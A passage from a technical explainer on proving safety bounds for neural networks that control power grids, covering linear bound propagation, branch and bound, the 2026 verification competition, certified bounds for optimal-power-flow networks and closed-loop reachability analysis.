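= x − 0.25x − 0.25x + 0.25

= 0.5x + 0.25

≤ 0.75, reached at x = 1

The lower bound swaps the lines:

y ≥ x − 0.5(0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5(−0.5x)

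= x − 0.25x − 0.25 − 0.25x

= 0.5x − 0.25

≥ −0.75, reached at x = −1

The next deviation is therefore at most 0.75 in size, which proves that it is smaller than 1. This bound is tighter than 1.5 because collecting the x terms lets most of the command cancel against the deviation that caused it.

The slope of 0.5 was arbitrary. If α is the slope of the lower line for ReLU(x), the upper bound becomes (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25. Its largest value is 1 for α = 0, 0.75 for α = 0.5, and 0.5 for α = 1. By symmetry, a slope of 1 for ReLU(−x) brings the lower bound to −0.5, so the best slopes give the exact answer here.

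Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so software can tune the slopes without making the bound unsound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the slopes in whatever direction tightens the bound. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap, because one set of lines has to cover the whole input range.

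The lines depend on l and h, which must now be computed for the hidden units too. Li and colleagues get the tightest values by running the same backward pass for each unit, treating that unit as the network's output. One pass takes about as long as the gradient calculation in a training step.

The method also extends beyond ReLUs to any operation that software can enclose between linear functions. Products are the important case for grids. Suppose v and w are two quantities that never fall below v₀ and w₀. Then (v − v₀)(w − w₀) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

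vw ≥ w₀v + v₀w − v₀w₀

which is linear in v and w. The other limits on v and w supply similar bounds, including upper ones. With lines for sines and cosines as well, the software can treat the policy, the plant model and the specification as one long formula and bound them together.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to prove the claim, the software can split the input range and bound each part separately. The bounding lines fit more closely over a smaller range, and some units no longer have inputs on both sides of zero. Branch and bound keeps splitting the unsettled parts until none remain.

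In the one-bus example, one split at zero is enough.

For x in [−1, 0]: ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = x + 0.5(−x) = 0.5x, which is in [−0.5, 0]

For x in [0, 1]: ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is in [0, 0.5]

Together the pieces give the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5], whatever slope the software used before. Splitting also improves interval arithmetic, but slowly. For x in [0, 1], its upper bound on y is still 1, and lowering the overall bound to 0.51 takes 100 equal pieces.

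The policy with the spike between x = 2.00 and x = 2.02 is a harder case. Suppose the software must prove that the next deviation stays within 5% for every x from −5 to 5. It computes linear bounds for a piece of that range. If the bounds don't prove the claim, it tests the midpoint, and if the claim holds there, it cuts the piece in half.

The first cut is at zero. On [−5, 0] the three extra units are off, and the bounds prove the claim immediately. The next cut, at 2.5, separates off [2.5, 5], where all three units are on and cancel exactly:

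(x − 2.00) − 2(x − 2.01) + (x − 2.02) = 0

Linear bounds preserve this cancellation and prove the claim there too. Interval arithmetic loses the cancellation and could only place the spike's contribution between −5,000 and 5,000 on that piece. Each later cut also leaves one half where the bounds can settle the claim and one half that contains the spike. At the ninth midpoint, x ≈ 2.012, the next deviation is about 9.3%, so the claim is false.

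The 101 evenly spaced tests missed the spike, but branch and bound can't prove the claim, because no sound bound can prove it on any piece of the input range that contains the spike.

With more than one input, the software also has to choose which one to split. A simple rule is to split the input with the widest range. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and split the input with the largest product, since it contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

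Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs, but halving the range of each of 99 loads would produce 2⁹⁹ pieces. For larger networks, many tools split on the ReLUs instead, handling the cases where a chosen unit is on and off separately. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the technique that builds these on-off conditions into the backward pass. Once every straddling unit has a fixed state, the network is linear on that piece, but n straddling units produce 2ⁿ pieces in the worst case.

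### Proved, violated or unknown

Alpha-beta-CROWN normally starts by trying to disprove the claim. It takes a large batch of inputs and moves each one in the direction that reduces the margin F fastest, keeping it inside X. If any input makes F negative, the result is "violated", with that input as the evidence. Anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once on that input.

If the search for a violation fails, the tool computes linear bounds in a single pass. If these are not tight enough, it starts branch and bound, which splits the range into smaller pieces. It keeps looking for violations as it splits, because they are often easier to find in a small piece than in the full range. The result is "proved" when no unsettled pieces remain.

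A verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time before settling the question. Ladner and colleagues report how often this happened with six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. Of two networks trained for the same task, the wider one timed out on 1,433 of 10,000 questions and the narrower one on 658.

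An unknown result is more useful if it comes with numerical bounds. E-Globe, the tool of Li, Kazi and colleagues, bounds the smallest margin from both sides. The relaxation gives a lower bound, and the input with the smallest margin found so far gives an upper bound. Splitting then narrows the gap. For a voltage limit of 1.05 pu, an engineer might learn that the highest voltage is between 1.046 and 1.052 pu. This range rules out a violation of more than 0.002 pu and would prove a limit of 1.06 pu, but it doesn't settle whether the voltage stays within 1.05 pu.

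### Why exact verification is hard

Faster computers and better bounds help, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some questions to remain difficult. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the early verifier Reluplex, proved that deciding whether any input in X violates the claim is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

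The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so the proof can show that verification is at least as hard by turning any such puzzle into a network of similar size.

Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can evaluate the clause "A or not B or C":

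c = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

If all three parts are false, the ReLU's input is 1 and c = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative and c = 1. The remaining difficulty is that inputs can take values like 0.4, which are neither true nor false. Two more ReLUs per variable detect these:

d = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between.

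Suppose a verifier tries to prove that no input makes every c equal to 1 and every d equal to 0. Any such input is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof that none exists shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

Ladner and colleagues describe 100 test networks built this way from random puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts, but four verifiers answered all 100 questions correctly, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

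The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Through the construction above, it implied that worst-case verification time must grow exponentially with the size of the network. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n), slightly less than exponential. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including any for neural networks, are no longer supported.

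The 2017 proof never used the hypothesis, so verification is still NP-complete. The P versus NP question, which remains open, asks whether any NP-complete problem has an algorithm whose time grows as a polynomial, such as n² or n³. The refutation also makes no immediate difference to someone verifying a controller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

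### The 2026 verification competition

The best public evidence of what verifiers can do in practice comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of similar cost, with a time limit for each question. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, because a false proof is much worse than no proof. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, ranging from image classifiers to aircraft collision avoidance.

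| Tool | Proved | Violated | Total solved | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best performers, as in 2025, combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. For some smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN still switches to the exact encoding, mixed-integer programming, after computing tight values of l and h with linear bounds. Vibecheck, which came second, mixes several of these methods. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

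SuperSimple, a baseline entry that doesn't split the range, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a violation, tries once to find a proof with linear bounds, and stops if that fails. It found 85% as many violations as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, it makes sense that the gap is larger for proofs, because a proof has to cover every piece of the range.

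Verification tools have made large progress on older problems. One group of 186 questions concerns 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The two leading tools also answered all 80 questions about the stability of a small drone's neural controller, while no other tool solved more than nine. On power dispatch, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions.

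The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it solved only 38 of 60 questions about much smaller classifiers that the organisers had selected partly because they were hard. The number of units that straddle zero over the input range matters more. Another group of questions illustrates this with networks that its designers rewrote to have more straddling units while computing exactly the same function. The two leading tools still solved all 120 questions, while PyRAT fell to 78%.

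The 94% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of getting an answer about a new controller. The people who propose the questions choose the input ranges and time limits, and many groups of questions return from earlier years, so developers can tune their tools to them. The organisers aim to reduce this tuning in future competitions. Many of the image questions also allow only tiny changes to a single picture, whereas a claim about a grid controller may have to cover every load from a quiet night to a winter peak.

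## How tight are the proven bounds for networks that set power dispatch?

Most published attempts to prove bounds for networks that set power dispatch come from one group at the Technical University of Denmark, which started in 2019 with an easier task.

### Certifying regions as safe or unsafe

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained networks to label operating points as safe or unsafe. In their main tests, a point counted as safe if the grid could lose any single line on a list without breaking a limit elsewhere, a standard requirement called N-1 security. The network for a 9-bus grid took four inputs: the outputs of two generators and a wind farm, and the size of one load. It had three layers of 50 ReLUs and labelled 98.3% of test points correctly.

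They then used the exact mixed-integer encoding to find the nearest input at which the label changes. Every point closer than that provably has the same label. Measured from the point where all four inputs are at their minimum, one network labelled everything safe until some input had risen by 32.7% of its range. But heavy sampling had already found an unsafe point at 31.7%. The certificate was correct but still covered unsafe points, because it guaranteed only the network's label, not the safety of the grid.

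That network was a sparse version, with 80% of its weights set to zero, which makes proofs much faster. For a full network with 17 inputs and 400 ReLUs on a 162-bus grid, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes, but it took 22 seconds for the sparse version, which was just as accurate. The certified unsafe region around zero generation reached 59.4% of the input range at first, and 65.2% once Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis excluded inputs for which supply could not match demand, compared with a true figure of 66.2%.

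The same solver also found 1,152 inputs that were close to training examples but that the sparse 9-bus network labelled wrongly. Retraining the network with these inputs raised its test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

### Exact worst cases for linear dispatch

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied how badly neural networks that choose the dispatch could violate a limit. They used DC-OPF, the linear approximation, so that the neural network and the grid together still formed a mixed-integer linear program. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

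They trained five networks for each of seven grids and recorded each network's worst violation among 100,000 solved cases, including the training data. They then used the solver to find the worst violation anywhere in the load range. The table gives the averages in MW over the five networks for four of the grids.

| Grid | Generator limits, worst in data | Generator limits, worst case | Line limits, worst in data | Line limits, worst case |
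|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57-bus | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300-bus | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation was almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load, although the average over the test cases was only 8 MW. The worst line violation was 33 times larger than any in the data. On the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no load in the range breaks a line limit.

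About half of the worst generator violations occurred at the slack generator, whose output the neural network doesn't choose. The slack generator covers the difference between the total load and the other generators' output, so errors in their settings can add up there. The worst violations also occurred at the edges of the training range. Venzke and colleagues reduced these violations by training on a wider range of loads than the one they wanted to certify.

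To save time, the encoding treated every ReLU that never switched in the 100,000 cases as permanently on or off, which applied to 56.5% of the units on average. The worst cases are therefore exact only if no untested load in the range switches one of these units.

The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop. Finding how far the network's dispatch can be from the optimal one is harder, because the solver must also handle the conditions for optimality. It could not finish this calculation within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

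### The AC equations

The full AC equations are nonlinear, which makes the exact problem much harder. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to find the worst line violation for an AC-OPF neural network on a grid of only 39 buses, but the solver had not determined the answer after five hours (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, 2022).

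Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis gave up on the exact answer and computed an upper bound that improves in rounds. Their networks also had a simpler job than dispatch. Given the voltages, they estimated the power entering the grid at each bus and the current in each line. The aim was to bound the largest gap between the network's estimate and the true equations, with loads up to 50% above or below nominal. The method, sequential targeted tightening, works as follows:

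1. Replace each product of two variables with a new variable. This gives a problem that a solver can handle reliably, but it allows values that no real product could take.
2. Solve for the largest error.
3. Check the solution against conditions that real products must meet. For example, if a and b can't be negative, then ab can't be negative either.
4. Add the conditions that the solution breaks most badly, and solve again.

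Every round gives a valid bound, and adding conditions can only lower it, so an engineer can stop at any time. A 14-bus example had 398 basic conditions and 158,404 possible products of two conditions, far too many to add at once. Adding eight products per round for four rounds made about 2,500 others hold as well.

For comparison, they gave the commercial solver Gurobi the exact problem and the same amount of time. Their bounds on the error in active power were on average 38 times tighter than Gurobi's on the 14-bus grid, 8 times tighter on 118 buses and 3,041 times tighter on 200 buses. The last figure is so large partly because Gurobi made so little progress, and the ratios don't measure how far the tighter bound is from the true value. The networks were tiny, with 25 to 100 ReLUs, and computing a single bound on the largest grid took about half an hour.

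Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, went back to the linear problem but used a much larger network, with 1,000 ReLUs, and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on a graphics processor. They wanted to check all 68 generator limits of a 300-bus grid at once, for loads within 25% of nominal. To do this, they added layers to the network that compute the smallest of the 68 margins, using the identity

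min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a is smaller, the ReLU gives zero and the result is a. Otherwise the ReLU gives a − b and the result is b. Repeating this on pairs of margins leaves only the smallest one.

With the real limits, the tool found a violation in about 6 seconds, compared with 35 for Gurobi. It also found one with the limits raised by 10%. With the limits raised by 20%, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The network can therefore exceed some generator's limit by more than 10%, but never by more than 20%, and would not be acceptable without a correction.

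### Building the bounds into training

One remedy for poor worst-case bounds is to train the network to have better ones. Giraud and colleagues did this for both of their AC-OPF designs, on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Their "power network" outputs generator settings, and their "voltage network" outputs the voltage at every bus. They generated 55,000 load patterns per grid, with each load between 60% and 100% of nominal, and kept 5,000 for testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units each.

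They trained two versions of each network. The ordinary version paid a penalty for violations in the training examples. The other version minimised

ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the average proved bounds for each type of limit)

where λ is a weight and each bound is a ceiling on a violation over the entire load range. Linear bound propagation computes these ceilings by a formula that depends smoothly enough on the network's weights for training to push them down like any other error.

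The order of training matters for the voltage network because power is a product of voltage and current, so a tight bound on power requires tight ranges for both. Training therefore added bounds on voltage and current to the loss after 50 passes through the data, and bounds on generator power after 300.

After training, Giraud and colleagues computed the final bounds with alpha-beta-CROWN, which can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold. They searched for the lowest threshold it could prove by repeatedly halving an interval. A proof lowered the upper end of the interval, while a counterexample or a timeout raised the lower end. The upper end is the certified bound, and it remains valid when time runs out. The time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

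The results for the voltage networks, in pu, were:

| Grid and training | Active power, worst in tests | Active power, certified | Voltage, worst in tests | Voltage, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus, ordinary | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.00 | 3.44 |
| 57-bus, with bounds | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118-bus, ordinary | 1.21 | 70.98 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 118-bus, with bounds | 1.48 | 2.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
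| 300-bus, ordinary | 3.80 | 171.85 | 0.13 | 2.73 |
| 300-bus, with bounds | 3.70 | 17.20 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793-bus, ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| 793-bus, with bounds | 0.76 | 4.66 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the usual base of 100 MW, 3,820 pu is 382,000 MW, or 29 times the total nominal load of the 793-bus grid. We learn almost nothing about the network from a bound that large. Some of the looseness probably comes from the step that turns voltages into currents. A line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu multiplies voltage differences by 5,000, which widens the bounds and turns a voltage error of 0.01 pu into a current error of about 50 pu.

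### Reading a test result next to a certified bound

The true worst case lies between the worst violation found in testing and the certified bound. The worst active-power violation is therefore between 0.75 and 3,820 pu for the ordinary 793-bus voltage network, and between 0.76 and 4.66 pu for the network trained with bounds.

The certified bound fell by a factor of about 820, but the test result hardly changed. The true worst case may have fallen a great deal, or it may have been 2 pu for both networks, with the second one easier to bound. Giraud and colleagues conclude that their training teaches the network the set of acceptable dispatches more precisely, which is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it. On the 57-bus grid, the worst violation in testing rose from 0.10 to 0.30 pu. An operator would still have good reason to prefer the second network, because a known ceiling of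 0.73 pu is far more useful than one of 68.89 pu.

The one-bus example shows why the gap is hard to interpret. For deviations between −5 and 5, the next deviation is at most 2.5% in the 101 tests of the original policy, while interval arithmetic proves a bound of 7.5%. The true worst case is 2.5%, so the entire gap comes from the loose bound. The policy with the spike gives the same test results, but its true worst case is about 11%. Any sound bound must be at least that high, so much of the gap would be real danger that the tests missed.

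The tests and the bounds also cover different loads. In the test data, loads tend to rise and fall together, as they do on a real grid. The certified bound covers every combination, including one town at 60% of nominal and its neighbour at 100%, so some of the worst cases may be patterns that an operator would never see.

Narrowing the load range can show why the bounds are loose. It brought nearly all the certified violations close to zero for the power networks, but large ones remained for the voltage networks even over very small ranges. Giraud and colleagues attribute these mainly to the nonlinear equations that link the network's outputs to the limits.

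### A bound on every limit is not a proof that every limit holds

A certified bound proves that a network never breaks a limit only if the bound is zero. Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify all the operating constraints of large AC-OPF networks, and they computed a bound for each type of limit in the voltage networks. Two of the bounds they report are zero to two decimal places: the one for line currents in the 57-bus voltage network and the one for generator voltages in the 118-bus power network. Both networks were trained with bounds.

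The certified bound on voltage violations for the 793-bus grid fell from 53.0 to 0.35 pu. Voltage limits usually lie about 0.05 pu from nominal, so the new bound is still seven times the normal margin. With an upper limit of 1.05 pu, the proof would not rule out a voltage of 1.40 pu. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may have to fall further before operators can use such networks widely.

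They are less worried about the generator violations because an operator can clamp a generator's setting, replacing any value above the maximum with the maximum and any below the minimum with the minimum. Nobody can clamp line currents or voltages across the grid this way, because they follow from the physics.

Clamping the generator settings enforces the generator limits, but it can invalidate the certified bounds on line currents and voltages, which describe the dispatch before clamping. A violation of 4.66 pu is 466 MW, about 3.5% of the grid's nominal load. If clamping removes that much power, other generators have to supply it, and the currents and voltages change. It would be better to include the clamp in the network before verifying it, since a few ReLUs can represent it exactly. This is easy for the network that outputs power, but harder for the one that outputs voltages, because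 its generator settings follow from those voltages.

### The cost in load balance

Another weakness of the voltage network is that its predicted voltages may not match the loads it received as input. The voltages on a grid determine how much power every bus supplies or consumes, so a predicted set of voltages implies a particular set of loads. A generator can make up the difference between the implied and actual load at its own bus, but a bus with only customers has no generator to adjust.

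On the 793-bus grid, training the voltage network with bounds lowered its average match to the load at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9% for active load and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive load. On the smaller grids, the match changed by about one percentage point at most, and on the 300-bus grid it improved.

The total for the whole grid looks much better, because surpluses at some buses cancel shortfalls at others. For the 793-bus network trained with bounds, the total matched to 98.7% for active power and 97.5% for reactive power. Both errors still exceed the 1% that Giraud and colleagues treat as acceptable.

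None of the certified bounds covers this mismatch. A proof that the predicted voltages stay within limits therefore applies to a grid with slightly different loads from the real one, and the real voltages could be worse than predicted.

### Why a power-flow solver blocks the proof

The power network doesn't have this problem. Its power-flow solver finds voltages that balance power at every bus, so the match with the loads is 100% whenever the solver converges.

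Bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of operations, but the number of corrections the solver makes depends on the input. Giraud and colleagues could therefore certify only the quantities the network outputs directly. On the 793-bus grid, training with bounds reduced the certified violation from 38.86 to 4.11 pu for generator power and from 2.83 to 0.09 pu for generator voltage. The line currents, the reactive power and the voltages at all other buses have no certified bound.

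Those missing bounds matter because, on the 300-bus grid, the power network trained with bounds overloaded a line by 1.77 pu in testing, compared with 0.36 pu for the corresponding voltage network. Replacing the solver with the power-flow equations would make a proof possible in principle, but it would produce the kind of problem that was still unsolved after five hours on a 39-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for ranges that provably contain the solver's answer.

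The power network is also slower than the voltage network. On the 793-bus grid, it was 140 times as fast as a conventional AC-OPF solver, including the time for its power-flow solver, while the voltage network was about 60,000 times as fast. An operator who accepts the smaller speedup gets a dispatch that balances at every bus but has fewer guarantees.

### Adding line outages

Operators also need to know whether a dispatch would survive the loss of a line or generator. This check, called contingency analysis, adds to the work of verification because each outage changes the grid equations.

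Chevalier and colleagues included outages in the proof by giving each line an on-off variable and allowing at most one line to be off. The verifier searches over loads and outages together. They tried this on a 4-bus grid with a neural network of four ReLUs. An exact solver proved that the network's dispatch kept flows within the line limits after any single outage, for each of six settings of those limits. A faster method, which let the on-off variables take values between on and off, succeeded only for the two loosest settings. The loads could vary only between 0 and 0.1 pu, so the test demonstrated the mathematics but did not provide a usable guarantee.

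A limit on the slope gives a simpler certificate for one outage at a time. Suppose a network predicts that a line would carry 90% of its rating after a certain outage. Suppose also that bound propagation proves that the prediction rises by at most 0.2 percentage points for each MW of load change, added up over all buses. The prediction then stays within the rating for any total change up to

(100 − 90) / 0.2 = 50 MW

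This certifies the prediction, just as the 2019 regions certified a label. To certify the line, an engineer needs the true loading at the starting point and a slope limit for the true equations. In the linear DC approximation, the engineer can calculate both directly and doesn't need the network. In the AC equations, the slope changes with the operating point, so the engineer has to prove a limit that holds across the whole region.

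### The competition benchmark

The verification competition's dispatch questions come from ml4acopf, a benchmark proposed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has 69 questions about nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. One part of each network predicts an AC-OPF solution from the loads, and the other uses squares, sines and cosines to calculate how far that solution breaks the limits. The questions cover generator, voltage and line limits, and the power balance at each bus. The Danish group's AC study gave no certified bound for the power balance.

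In 2025, the benchmark was in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, it was in the main track, with an average time limit of ten minutes per question.

The competition questions are much narrower than a bound over the whole load range. Each one takes a single load pattern with a known good solution and lets the loads vary around it. The question is whether a violation can then exceed a chosen tolerance, which may be well above zero. The proposers adjusted the size of the variation and the tolerance by checking whether a simple search could easily find a violation. Each proof covers only the loads near one pattern, so covering the full range this way would take an impossibly large number of proofs, just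 as testing every combination of loads would take an impossibly large number of tests.

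## What happens when the controller's actions feed back into the grid?

A proof about a voltage or frequency controller has to cover sequences of states, because each command affects the next measurement. Looseness in a bound can grow with each step, so a bound that is slightly loose after one step can be too loose to be useful after ten.

### The reachable set

Suppose the system starts somewhere in a set R₀. The reachable set Rₜ contains every state the closed loop can be in after t steps:

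Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) + w, for every x in Rₜ and every w in W }

W is the set of possible disturbances, such as the effect of a cloud passing over solar panels. If R₀ to R₁₀ all lie within the voltage limits, no trajectory can break a limit in the first ten steps.

Software can rarely compute Rₜ exactly. With a ReLU network and a linear plant model, Rₜ consists of flat-sided pieces called polytopes, and *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) tracks these pieces over a finite number of steps. But a network with n units can split each piece into as many as 2ⁿ smaller ones at every step. Curved functions are even harder to represent exactly. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that no polynomial of any degree can map a box onto the exact graph of a sigmoid,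 a smooth S-shaped function used in many networks.

Tools therefore compute a larger set R̂ₜ that encloses Rₜ. If R̂ₜ contains every state reachable at step t, and R̂ₜ₊₁ contains every state that can follow from R̂ₜ, then R̂ₜ₊₁ contains every state reachable at step t+1. When all the enclosures lie within the limits, the tool has a proof. When one crosses a limit, the result is "unknown", because the part outside may contain no state that the system can reach.

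### One step of the computation

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) describes the basic loop, in which the enclosed output of the network becomes the input of the plant model. In full, a step goes like this:

1. Start with the current enclosure R̂ₜ.
2. Bound the policy over R̂ₜ, for example with linear bounds, to get a set of possible commands.
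3. Push the states and commands through the plant model.
4. Widen the result by the largest possible disturbance in each direction.
5. Enclose it in a simpler shape if its description has become too long, check it against the limits, and return to step 1.

If the plant runs in continuous time, the software also has to enclose the states between one command and the next.

### Ten steps of the one-bus example

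This example uses the original two-unit policy, starts from any deviation between −1% and 1%, and leaves out the disturbance for now. Interval arithmetic multiplies the width of this range by 1.5 at every step, and linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 multiply it by 0.75. The true multiplier is 0.5. The table gives the largest deviation, in per cent, that each method allows.

| Steps | True set | Linear bounds | Interval arithmetic |
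|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

The interval enclosure crosses the 5% limit at the fourth step. By the tenth step, it allows a voltage of 1.577 pu, although the real voltage is within 0.001% of nominal.

The cause is that the analysis loses the dependence between state and command, which already made the one-step bound of 1.5 too wide. No trajectory reaches 1.5, but the next step of the analysis includes it as a possible state and pairs it with a command of −0.75. The unreachable states get further from the real ones with each step.

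Linear bounds are also about 58 times too wide by the end, but this does no harm here because their multiplier is still below one. The results are similar with a disturbance of up to 0.1% per step. The true deviation settles within 0.2% and the linear bound within 0.4%, while the interval bound reaches 69% after ten steps.

### Keeping track of the dependence

Many tools for verifying closed loops combine a network verifier with a separate tool for the plant. If the verifier passes on only a range of commands, the link between each state and its command is lost. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) keeps this link by carrying the same symbols through both parts.

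A zonotope is a set of the form

x = c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₖgₖ, with every ε between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the g's are fixed vectors called generators. In the one-bus example, the starting set is x = ε₁. The command is 0.5ε₁ plus an error of at most 0.25 from the two ReLU relaxations, and because the same ε₁ appears in both, subtracting leaves 0.5ε₁ plus the error. That gives 0.75, the same as the linear bound.

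Zonotopes help more when a system has several variables. A generator's angle and frequency tend to oscillate together, so suppose that, in suitable units, each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees. A square of starting states keeps its size and returns to its original position after ten steps. But a tool that draws an upright box around the states at each step has to make the box √2 times wider each time, because the rotation tilts the previous one. After ten steps the box is 32 times too wide in each direction, which is known as the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids this because the tool can rotate the vectors that define it.

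Plant equations with products and sines bend sets into curved shapes. Polynomial zonotopes represent these shapes by multiplying the ε's together. Taylor models write the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. A Taylor expansion is very accurate near one point but may fail over a wide set. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, Xie and Alanwar found that an enclosure based on a tenth-degree Taylor polynomial was 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, because the series only converges for x between −0.2 and 0.2. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted over all of −1 to 1, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. On some closed loops, switching to the Chebyshev polynomial was enough to change the result from "unknown" to "proven".

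The simplest remedy is to split the starting set. With interval arithmetic, 12 equal pieces are enough to prove that the one-bus deviation stays within 5% for ten steps. Proving this for twenty steps would take 666 pieces, because each piece still grows by half at every step. With 16 state variables, cutting each range into 12 would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ pieces, so it matters which ranges are cut. The symbols help here too, because they show which starting variable contributes most to the width of the final set.

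### Working backward with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) distinguishes forward reachability, which finds where the system could end up, from backward reachability, which finds the states from which it could reach a given set. If that set contains the violations, backward reachability finds the dangerous starting states.

Let l(x) be the margin to the nearest limit, so l(x) = 5 − |x| in the one-bus example. For a fixed controller and a final time T, define

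V_T(x) = l(x)

Vₜ(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest value of Vₜ₊₁(f(x, π(x)) + w) over all w in W

V is then the smallest margin that disturbances can produce from x onward, so x is safe if V is positive. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version, in which V solves a partial differential equation.

The policy with the spike near x = 2.01 shows why looking several steps ahead matters. From x = 4.02, it halves the deviation to 2.01, which is within the limit, so a one-step check passes. The next step raises the deviation to about 11%, so V is about −6 at both 4.02 and 2.01.

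This method doesn't have to fit the reachable set into a box or zonotope, so it avoids the wrapping effect. But solvers usually store V on a grid of points. With 100 points per state variable, three variables need a million points and four need 100 million. A frequency-control model with 16 variables would need 10³², which no computer can store. A grid can also miss features between its points. One with a spacing of 0.1 would miss the spike, as the 101 tests did.

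### When the measurements are imprecise

The standard method assumes that the controller receives the exact state, but real meters have errors. If the true deviation is x and the meter reads x + e, the one-bus controller commands 0.5(x + e), and the next deviation is 0.5x − 0.5e. An error of up to 0.2% therefore acts like a disturbance of up to 0.1%.

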